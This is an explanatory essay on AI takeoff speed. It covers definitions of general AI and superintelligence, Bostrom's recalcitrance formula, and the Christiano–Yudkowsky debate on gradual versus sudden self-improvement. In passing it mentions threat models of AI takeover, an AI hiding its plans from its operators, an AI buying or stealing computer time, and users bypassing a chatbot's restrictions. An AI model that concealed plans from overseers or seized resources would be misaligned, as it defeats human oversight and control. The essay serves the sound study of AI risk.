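# Could a more capable AI be built safely from the start, and would general AI become superintelligent quickly or slowly?

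## What general AI, superintelligence and takeoff mean

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work about as well as a competent person. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers call the transition from one to the other takeoff, and they disagree about how long it would take. Some expect days or months, and others expect decades. They also disagree about whether developers could make an AI safe before it becomes highly capable, or would have to build it first and correct it afterwards.

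The speed of takeoff affects whether a more capable AI must be safe from the start, because correcting faults takes time. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety center CeSIA, gives the example of users finding a way to make a chatbot ignore its restrictions, which the developer can fix in the next version. Developers can keep finding and fixing faults this way in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the system may become too powerful to modify before a fix is ready, so its protections have to work the first time. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, since humanity would have time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI the goals its makers intend). *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments that speakers make about AI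 risk, records a similar argument that physical limits on AI's growth will prevent a fast takeoff and so give society time to observe, debate and respond.

People who worry about safety may in turn try to change the speed of AI development. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that under many assumptions the best course is to reach general AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, while safety work lowers the risk. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher long associated with the expectation of a slow takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Christiano calls for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Such forecasts rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces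 better AI. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that AI is already speeding up research.

### Where human level lies

Most of the literature calls general AI "AGI", for artificial general intelligence. The term has several definitions, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. Some definitions require the ability to do most economically valuable work, others the mental range of a well-educated adult, and others the ability to automate AI research. The choice of definition affects forecasts a good deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of that 69-year gap is reasonable, because automating labor requires firms to adopt the machines,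 and Sarma and colleagues accordingly separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment and its effects on society. But they also report that wording alone can move the estimates by ten to fifteen years, even within a single definition.

Even an agreed definition would not draw a sharp line between general AI and earlier systems, because AI systems have uneven abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took a well-educated adult as the standard and adapted the tests psychologists use on people to score ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57%. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. These scores are old by now, but they show the problem with using an average. A system with full marks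 for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90% and still be unable to learn a job by doing it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because it lets strength in one ability make up for a severe weakness in another.

One remedy is to require human-level ability in every area. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, to see whether it beats the median person on all ten or only on some. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested fail this kind of standard, however well they do on their best subjects. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a looser standard, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first general AI will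 already be superhuman on many tasks, since current models are superhuman in many respects without being general enough. The achievements it lists for 2026 include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

How long takeoff appears to last depends on the definition of general AI. If general AI must match people at everything, including the tasks hardest for AI, it will be far ahead of them at most things by the time it qualifies. Takeoff will then look short, because much of the progress towards superintelligence will have happened before takeoff is counted as starting. A looser definition makes takeoff look longer. Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential model for forecasting AI, remarks in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that the people who expect general AI earliest tend to have a weaker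 version of it in mind, and that this makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ. The scale in Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI", which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes, runs from the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, through the 90th and 99th, to a top level that exceeds all humans. AlphaGo, which beat the best players at the board game Go, reaches the 99th percentile only as a narrow system, so it is not a superintelligence under any of these definitions. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system could outperform every individual expert and still fall far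 short of this standard.

### Arrival, duration and continuity

People who argue about "how soon" often mean different things. Some mean when general AI will arrive, and forecasters call estimates of that date timelines. Others mean how long takeoff will last after that date. Someone could consistently expect general AI in 2028 and a takeoff of forty years, or general AI in 2070 and a takeoff of a week. Cotra suspects that many people who do not worry much about AI now hold the first kind of view, accepting very early dates for general AI but expecting it to transform the world only slowly.

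Forecasts often combine when general AI will arrive with how quickly it will then improve. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's lower estimate could mean that he expects general AI to arrive later or to improve more slowly once it arrives. His median date for full automation, 2040, suggests that much of the difference is about arrival. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically very shortly after that. Someone could accept the first claim without accepting the last.

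A takeoff can be both fast and continuous. It is continuous if progress makes no sudden jumps above its earlier trend, however steep that trend is. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff is an example. In it, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year, with no large step along the way. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the next.

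A slow takeoff can still include jumps. In a takeoff lasting thirty years, for example, systems might improve a little each year for a decade. Then somebody discovers a far more efficient way to train them, and within a month they gain as much as they would have in eight years at the old rate. Progress returns to its former pace until a similar discovery a decade later. Developers would have decades overall to fix problems, but almost no warning of the jumps, when the fixes would be needed. This is why CeSIA connects continuity to testing. If capabilities grow smoothly, developers can test safety measures on weaker systems and be more confident that the measures will still work on stronger ones. The chapter cites nuclear weapons as a past jump in explosive power, and computer processors as a technology that improved continuously. Jumps have been rare in the history of technology, which is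 some evidence for a continuous takeoff.

Christiano popularized the term "slow takeoff" for a smooth takeoff, which need not be slow. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. This is possible because weaker systems, if they are already useful, attract investment and help with research before general AI exists.

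### Three measures of speed

The most direct measure of takeoff speed is the one Bostrom used, the time it takes to get from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, lists the three speeds he distinguished. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Many later writers, and the chapters that follow, count a takeoff of some months as fast too. The measure is simple and fits the concern about safety well, since it gives the time available for a response. But it needs a starting point and an end point, and neither is sharp. Bostrom now declines to define general AI or superintelligence precisely, and allows that there may be no single moment at which anyone launches a superintelligence.

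Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead of elapsed time. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The periods can't overlap because an economy that doubles in one year will normally also have doubled over the four years ending on the same date. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%, so even a slow takeoff would include a period of extraordinary growth before the explosive kind. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which recounts a debate between Christiano and the fast-takeoff theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that Christiano expected a slow takeoff but gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

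History gives some support to the expectation of a slow takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a span four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have no precedent in the last five thousand years. But Christiano, quoted by CeSIA, compares even a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that runs ten to a hundred times faster.

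*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that this test can mislead because output can be a poor guide to what AI is capable of. Suppose that AI accounts for a thousandth of the world economy and that its output grows tenfold every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output is 1% higher after one year, 10% higher after two years, and double after three. The first one-year doubling begins about five weeks into the third year, when output has risen by only an eighth and no four-year doubling is close to complete. By Christiano's test this takeoff is fast, although AI's output grew at a constant rate throughout. The test can also miss a very capable system that a laboratory has not deployed, which could become dangerous without having added anything to world output.

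Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace at which human scientists and engineers have improved things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the last twenty years or so. Cotra then asks how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work in these fields. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces in months, weeks or even days what would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but this depends on factories and machines as well as software, so the world takes some years to become unrecognizable. Cotra suspects that many skeptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI would make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down.

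This yardstick makes the stakes easier to judge because it is based on what superintelligence is supposed to accomplish. If a six-month lead in AI gives a country weapons centuries ahead of its rivals', it can probably impose its will on them, but a one-year lead in weapons would probably not be enough. However, the yardstick gives late warning. Cotra notes that on the fast view, physical technology hardly improves while the AI itself is improving rapidly. Anyone watching only batteries and spacecraft would see little change until a superintelligence already existed. Elapsed time is therefore a better measure of takeoff for questions of safety, even though its start and end points are unclear.

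### Training, and two senses of "from the start"

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. In pretraining, a computer gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts a huge body of data, such as the next word in a text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Training compute is the total number of calculations used in training. For the largest models, it has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Better algorithms also achieve more with each calculation, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain.

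Developers commonly pretrain a model first and teach it how to behave later, once it already knows a great deal. Building an AI "safely from the start" can mean instilling the limits or motives they want from the first stage of training, before the system is capable enough for their absence to matter. Developers could do this with the familiar design by changing what the model learns and when.

The phrase can also mean designing a capable system afresh instead of strengthening a weaker one with known faults. Developers could do this and still add safeguards late, or they could add safeguards early to an existing design. A system's origins matter because training is expensive. CeSIA describes a future in which most advanced systems are variations on a few base models that only a handful of organizations can afford to train. A basic flaw in the shared design or training could then affect all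 of them at once. But their similarity is also a reason not to abandon existing designs too readily, since a method that makes one system safe may work on similar ones, while developers would have to test it again on a different kind of system.

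## The argument that human-level AI would improve quickly

People who expect a fast takeoff usually argue that building AI is a job for an intelligent mind, so an AI that can do the job will speed up its own improvement. The argument has five premises:

1. AI research is intellectual work.
2. A human-level AI can do that work.
3. A better AI does it better.
4. Each gain in ability speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.
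5. Nothing outside this loop holds it back.

The statistician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, it "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He argued that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces an earlier version by Good to 1959 and quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip us.

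Good's argument starts from a machine that is already far above human level, so it leaves open how long it would take to get there. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by separating three levels of AI: as intelligent as an average person, more intelligent than any person, and as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step to the next level needs its own argument for why it would happen soon. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks that "within years" would not be unreasonable. Someone can therefore accept an intelligence explosion without expecting a fast takeoff.

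### Whether AI could do AI research

Most AI research is done on computers. Researchers think of a change to a model or its training, write the code, run it and study the results. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists parts of this work that AI has already done, including finding better training algorithms, designing a more efficient way to multiply grids of numbers, and helping write the code for new AI systems.

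In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding objects that human ingenuity is only one component in the design of new machines. Engineers already depend on software for calculations that no person could do, so superhuman abilities are already helping to build better machines. This is true, but it doesn't refute the premise that AI research is intellectual work. If computers finish their part in seconds and people take weeks over theirs, the human part determines how long the research takes, and replacing the people could make it much faster.

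A human-level AI might not be able to do this research, because the definition asks only for competence at most intellectual work, and most competent people could not improve a leading AI model. Chalmers replies that the method that produced the AI can probably be extended, which does not require the AI to do any research at this stage. If developers trained it with a learning algorithm, they can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Not every way of making a human-level mind can be extended like this. Getting better at having children does not produce geniuses, and a more exact software copy of a brain would not be more intelligent. The learning methods behind today's AI do seem to be extendible, but human developers would have to do much of the extending, at human speed, until the AI was a good enough researcher to take over. That period is part of takeoff too, and recursive self-improvement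 would do little to shorten it.

### Whether better AI would be better at research

Chalmers thinks the argument depends above all on his proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, an AI that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and after 49 such steps intelligence would have grown more than a hundredfold. As evidence, Chalmers says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing the computer and designing nothing of importance. I doubt that this is strong evidence, since many people contributed to the computer, and we can't infer much about the usual effect of greater intelligence from one famous success.

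A deeper objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity. Vinding regards it as a large collection of tools that happen to occur together in people, and compares IQ to a country's GDP. Both figures are informative and sum up many different things, but nobody fears that a country's GDP will explode once it reaches a certain level.

Chalmers replies that the argument does not require general intelligence, only one ability that amplifies itself. Programming may be one, because a better programmer can write a program that is even better at programming. Other abilities would then improve to the extent that they depend on programming or on the ability to build systems that have them.

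This reply keeps the premise but supports a weaker conclusion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Performance may level off where no such check exists. An AI could then become extraordinarily good at programming, for example, but remain mediocre at diplomacy. It would not be a superintelligence, although it could still be dangerous.

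### Bostrom's formula

Whether the gains outrun the difficulty is a question about quantities, and Bostrom gave it a formula. In the version that *Superintelligence 6* sets out, the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how little it gains from a given amount of effort. In symbols,

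dI/dt = O/R,

where I is capability, t is time, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance.

Suppose that the AI does all the research, so that the effort equals its capability and O = I. Let capability start at 1 and grow at first at a rate of 1 a year. What happens next depends on how resistance changes as the AI improves:

- If resistance stays constant at 1, then dI/dt = I. Capability grows exponentially, as I = e^t.
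- If resistance rises in proportion to capability, so that R = I, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra effort. Then dI/dt = 1 and I = 1 + t, which is steady linear growth.
- If resistance falls as capability rises, so that R = 1/I, then dI/dt = I². The solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which runs to infinity at the end of the first year.

The time that each doubling takes makes the difference plain:

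| Resistance | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| Proportional to I | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Falls as 1/I | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

When resistance falls as 1/I, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a year. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar mechanism in 1985. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and AIs running on those computers become the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, but the AIs then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. Physical limits would prevent this, but the formula might describe growth well for some time before they took effect.

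Even exponential growth need not be explosive. Princeton CITP, a university center for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but takes about seventy years to double. The formula gives no starting rate, and *Superintelligence 6* objects that Bostrom's case is too qualitative to show that AI would behave differently from other technologies.

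The shape of the curve also depends on how one measures capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth to infinity in finite time depends less on the choice of scale, because when a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Calling progress "linear" or "exponential", however, means little without specifying the units.

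Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely because he expected the effort put into improving AI to rise and the difficulty of improving it to fall. Effort would rise because human-level AI would attract investment, and it would rise faster once the AI did most of the work of improving itself, a point he called crossover. Difficulty might be low because developers could buy more chips, because the AI could learn from everything people have written, or because an otherwise ready system had lacked only one insight.

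None of these reasons is decisive. *Superintelligence 6* observes that a single insight seldom transforms a large project, and one could say the same of any unfinished technology. More investment may not help much either. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply in the early 1980s, but measures of progress in the field showed surprisingly little connection with it. Fast growth also requires resistance to stay low all the way from crossover to superintelligence, a much stronger claim than that it will be low at human level.

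Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that resistance will rise, because an AI would make the easiest improvements first and then have to search for harder ones. If resistance rises in step with effort, growth is linear and there is no explosion. Benthall is not quite right that Bostrom never considers this, since Bostrom expected diminishing returns from several ways of raising intelligence, such as better diet and the improvement of software copies of brains. The objection is still serious, and Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the loop. If a gain of 10% led to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, an AI could improve itself forever without becoming more than about 21% better than it was at the start.

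Benthall also tries to show that resistance must eventually become infinite, at least for an AI that changes only its own software. Intelligence depends on prediction, and there are four ways to predict better. An AI can calculate more accurately until it makes no errors, and faster until it reaches the limit of its chips. It can also use more data or start from better assumptions, but both require new data from the outside world. Self-improvement by software alone must therefore stop somewhere, though not necessarily near human level, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring people close to the limit. An AI that could obtain more chips and data also would not have to rely on software alone.

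*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) presents the disagreement as one about the return on using intelligence to improve intelligence. If the return is too low, the result is what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. This would happen if, for example, an AI needed ten times as much computing power for each equal step in performance. Millions of copies of a great mathematician would then accomplish little more than a single copy. A return slightly above break-even would speed up the economy gradually, and a much higher one would cause an intelligence explosion. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. But he admits that nobody has a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI, so on theoretical grounds this premise is the least certain of the five.

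### Speed, copying and spare chips

Even without new discoveries, a human-level AI would have some advantages over human researchers, such as speed. *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Models already write text and computer code far faster than people can, though an AI would not think ten million times faster than a person, because a modern model needs billions of calculations to produce a single word.

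Copying may matter more, because developers can duplicate a trained model as a file, while a human researcher takes over twenty years to raise and educate. The number of copies they can run depends on how many chips they have, and training a large model requires many. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two calculations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters. In the time it took to train the model, the same chips could therefore run the finished model on three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

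Suppose developers trained a human-level AI on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Their chips could then run it on 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million tokens a second. If each copy worked at ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, there would be about 580,000 copies. Chips are often much less efficient at producing text than at training, so the true figure might be a tenth of that, or 58,000. But each copy would work 168 hours a week, so together they would work as many hours as more than 240,000 full-time employees.

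That many copies would not do 240,000 people's worth of useful research. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and identical copies may be especially prone to have the same ideas. If useful output grew only as the square root of the number of workers, a hundred times as many workers would produce ten times as much. The copies would also need chips for their experiments, which would leave fewer chips to run the copies themselves. Developers could reduce the duplication, but not eliminate it, by giving copies different tasks or by running fewer copies at higher speed.

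Another advantage is that copies of an AI can share what they learn. If one copy learns a skill and this changes its parameters, developers can give the same parameters to all the others. People teach each other slowly, and much of an expert's knowledge comes from years of practice. An AI might need that practice too, but only one copy would have to do it.

A hardware overhang is spare computing power that a new AI can use immediately. Bostrom imagined a project that reaches human level on modest hardware and then buys far more. *Superintelligence 6* objects that if extra hardware was affordable and useful, the developers would surely have bought it already. This is convincing, and today's developers do buy all the chips they can. It is less convincing about the chips used for training, because they can't run copies of the new model until it has been trained. Even so, the developers were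 probably running many copies of their previous model, so the new one would improve the quality of their AI workers rather than the number, unless the previous model was nearly useless for research.

Bostrom similarly suggested that an AI of human intelligence might become much more capable by quickly reading the whole internet. But models are now trained on much of the internet long before they reach human level, so most of that gain has already been made. Critics add that Bostrom confuses how fast a finished superintelligence could absorb data with how fast people can learn to build one. A machine that could read every book in a day might still take decades to invent. One reply is that AIs would be doing the inventing by then, but this assumes that AI can do the research and that the gains outpace any increase in difficulty, so fast reading adds nothing to the argument for quick improvement.

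### Chips, energy and waiting time

Ordinary technology gives a reason to doubt the last premise, that nothing outside the loop holds it back. Ramez Naam, a software engineer whom Vinding quotes, points out that the chipmaker Intel uses computers to design its chips. Faster chips make those computers faster, which helps Intel design the next chips. Technology has therefore been improving itself for decades, but Intel has not grown explosively. Its growth slowed as it became larger, as growth usually does in big technology companies.

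The usual reply is that such loops are weak. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The loop would be strong if Google's products did nearly all the work of improving themselves, as human-level AI would. Yudkowsky makes the related point that people, including Intel's engineers, have used their discoveries to make better tools, such as computers, but could never use them to enlarge their own brains or speed up their own neurons.

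Naam's example still shows that feedback alone does not produce an explosion, because other things can slow progress. Vinding argues that they would slow AI too. If a million times as many programmers went to work on AI software, chip production and energy supply would soon limit progress instead. Waiting for experiments can also limit progress. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments to finish, an AI that made the thinking instantaneous would only double the project's speed.

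Yudkowsky expects an AI to find ways around many of these limits. It could make its software more efficient, or buy or steal time on existing computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, describes a slower route through the economy, in which companies use AI to make money and spend it on better AI. Only the software route could produce a fast takeoff, since factories and power stations take years to build.

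The speed of such a process depends on both how much each cycle of improvement achieves and how long it takes. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because some neutrons emerged after a delay. If each neutron had still led to 1.0006 new ones but none had been delayed, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

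*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies this point to AI. Bostrom's formula treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish a better version before that version can start work. In the earlier case, where resistance falls as 1/I, each step would add the square of the current capability, so capability would go from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is extremely fast, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the steps keep getting shorter without limit, which they probably couldn't. An AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a new training run takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Growth would speed up while the cycles were getting shorter, then perhaps settle into a faster exponential, and level off when it reached some other limit.

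Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is a lack of motivation among people or the AIs themselves. Governments might forbid the work, or the AIs might decide that building a more capable successor was not in their interests.

A takeoff could create problems for safety without being explosive. If AI made AI research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Developers would have one year to do safety work they would otherwise have had ten years to do, unless AI sped up that work as well.

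## The argument that the change would be gradual

The argument for quick improvement starts with an AI that can already do AI research well. People who expect a gradual takeoff mostly argue about what the world would be like when that AI arrived. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued that many groups would have AI of similar quality, so none could quickly get far ahead of the rest. In 2018 Christiano argued that somewhat weaker AI would already have transformed the economy. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

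### Many parts and many builders

Hanson argued for gradual change in a long blog debate with Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single moment when industrialization happened. An AI that could do most intellectual work would need many parts. One group might have the best vision software and another the best planning software, and they would buy or copy each other's work. A project that kept everything secret would have to develop all the parts itself, so it would probably fall behind the groups that traded.

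Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to keep improving its best tools in private, rather than sell them, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something as important as the first animal brains or the invention of farming, and he thought AI could be that important.

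Hanson's argument is mainly about whether one group would pull ahead of the others, and less about how fast they would all improve. If a hundred companies traded freely and each improved its AI a thousandfold in a month, none would dominate, but takeoff would still be fast. The argument also assumes that ability comes in separate parts. Yudkowsky thinks systems such as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, refute this assumption, because GPT-3 learned a wide range of tasks in a single training process. That is good evidence that developers don't have to assemble general AI from many specialized products, but weaker evidence that rivals will fall behind, since they can copy the methods behind a general system too.

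### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's argument, from an essay called "Takeoff speeds", does not depend on how many parts an AI has. It has four premises:

1. Before anyone can build an AI that transforms research almost overnight, someone can build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI is already very useful.
3. Many people are trying to build useful AI and can pay for it, so someone builds the slightly worse one when it becomes possible.
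4. People put it to use.

If all four premises are true, weaker AI will already have changed the world a great deal by the time an AI arrives that could transform research overnight. This is why Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The profit motive supports the third premise. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI that would let it take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could probably have raised $5 billion to train a weaker one that would transform the economy, and earned enormous profits in those six months.

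Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed what this implies for recursive self-improvement. Christiano proposed asking how long any given AI would take to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. Early systems might take many years, but the time would fall as people built better ones, and Christiano guessed it might halve each year. The table shows what would happen if the time started at 16 years.

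| Year in which people build the AI | Time it needs to improve itself | Year in which it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 years | 16 |
| 1 | 8 years | 9 |
| 2 | 4 years | 6 |
| 3 | 2 years | 5 |
| 4 | 1 year | 5 |
| 5 | 6 months | 5½ |

The systems that finish first need a year or two. An AI that could do the same work in an hour would not exist until about year 17, twelve years after the first systems had finished. Starting from 30 or 100 years instead of 16 would change the dates, but the first system to finish would still need between one and two years. If the time halved every month, it would need between one and two months. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on how fast people were improving AI beforehand. Christiano made the same point by asking why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. It should overtake them when it is about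 as fast as they are.

A gradual takeoff could still be fast and dangerous. In the fastest scenario Christiano found plausible, AI's output doubles once a year while people do the research. After AI takes over the research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, so all the later doublings fit into a single year unless growth hits a limit. A gradual takeoff could therefore be as short as the one Christiano now fears. He also thought the danger of AIs having the wrong goals hardly depended on takeoff speed, although he thought a fast takeoff would make it more important to prepare in advance.

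Christiano sometimes describes his view as one in which AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky rejected this description in his commentary on the essay, which precedes their debate in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from today, and that these effects come sooner only relative to superintelligence.

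### Why a slightly worse AI might not be very useful

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but denies that it must be nearly as useful. A small improvement in a technology can make a large difference to its effects. No cryptocurrency before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations has almost no economic value if it still needs a driver for the rest. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide all of them might act.

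Self-improvement could have a threshold, as a nuclear chain reaction does. In a reactor where each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, a single neutron starts a chain of about a thousand before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. An AI just below the threshold might never become a superintelligence however long it ran, so the table above would begin with several rows of "never". Yudkowsky did not think GPT-3 could become one even with a billion times as long to think. But a threshold alone doesn't make growth fast. At 1.001, the reaction needs about 700 generations to double, and it becomes explosive only if the number of new neutrons per neutron keeps rising. Christiano could therefore accept the threshold and still expect AI to spend years just above it. The two agreed that an AI able to reach superintelligence in two years would exist before one able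 to do it in two hours, but disagreed about whether the gap between them would be more than two years.

Yudkowsky also doubts that enough people will be working on the right approach. When the Wright brothers built their aircraft, much of the world was spending money on transport, but very little of it went into aircraft like theirs. Similarly, companies could spend a trillion dollars on AI while a small team tried an unusual design that turned out to matter far more. Christiano replies that big jumps happen where few people work, and that a very promising design would attract investment before it became powerful. This is reasonable but hard to test, because anyone can describe a field as crowded or neglected by drawing its boundaries differently.

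Regulation might also delay the economic effects of weaker AI. Yudkowsky observed that scientists can design a vaccine in a day but then need much longer to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. World output might grow at its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules appeared. Cotra and Christiano answered that AI could bring huge gains in chip design, manufacturing and logistics, which face fewer such obstacles. Christiano would, however, expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI for AI research and then changed their minds after it had become very capable.

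### The argument from human evolution

The most important evidence for a sudden change is our own species. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, and our brains still have much in common. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, people have roughly four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which have about four times as many as rhesus monkeys. The step from chimpanzee to human led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spacecraft, while the step from monkey to chimpanzee produced a somewhat cleverer animal.

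Yudkowsky argues that natural selection, which adds a few genes at a time, could not have given people a separate new ability for every subject they have since mastered. It selected their ancestors for tasks like making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could later design a nuclear power station. He concludes that some fairly small change must have improved thinking in general. If a similar change is possible in AI, developers might find it without much warning. They could then run the new design on a hundred times as many chips, whereas evolution could not make a human brain a hundred times larger.

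A rough calculation illustrates how little warning there might be, though there is no good reason to think that AI progress and evolution run at proportional speeds. Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution since the Cambrian period. The same share of the history of AI, counted from the mid-1950s, is about a year. An AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee would add little to the economy, so going from there to human abilities in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

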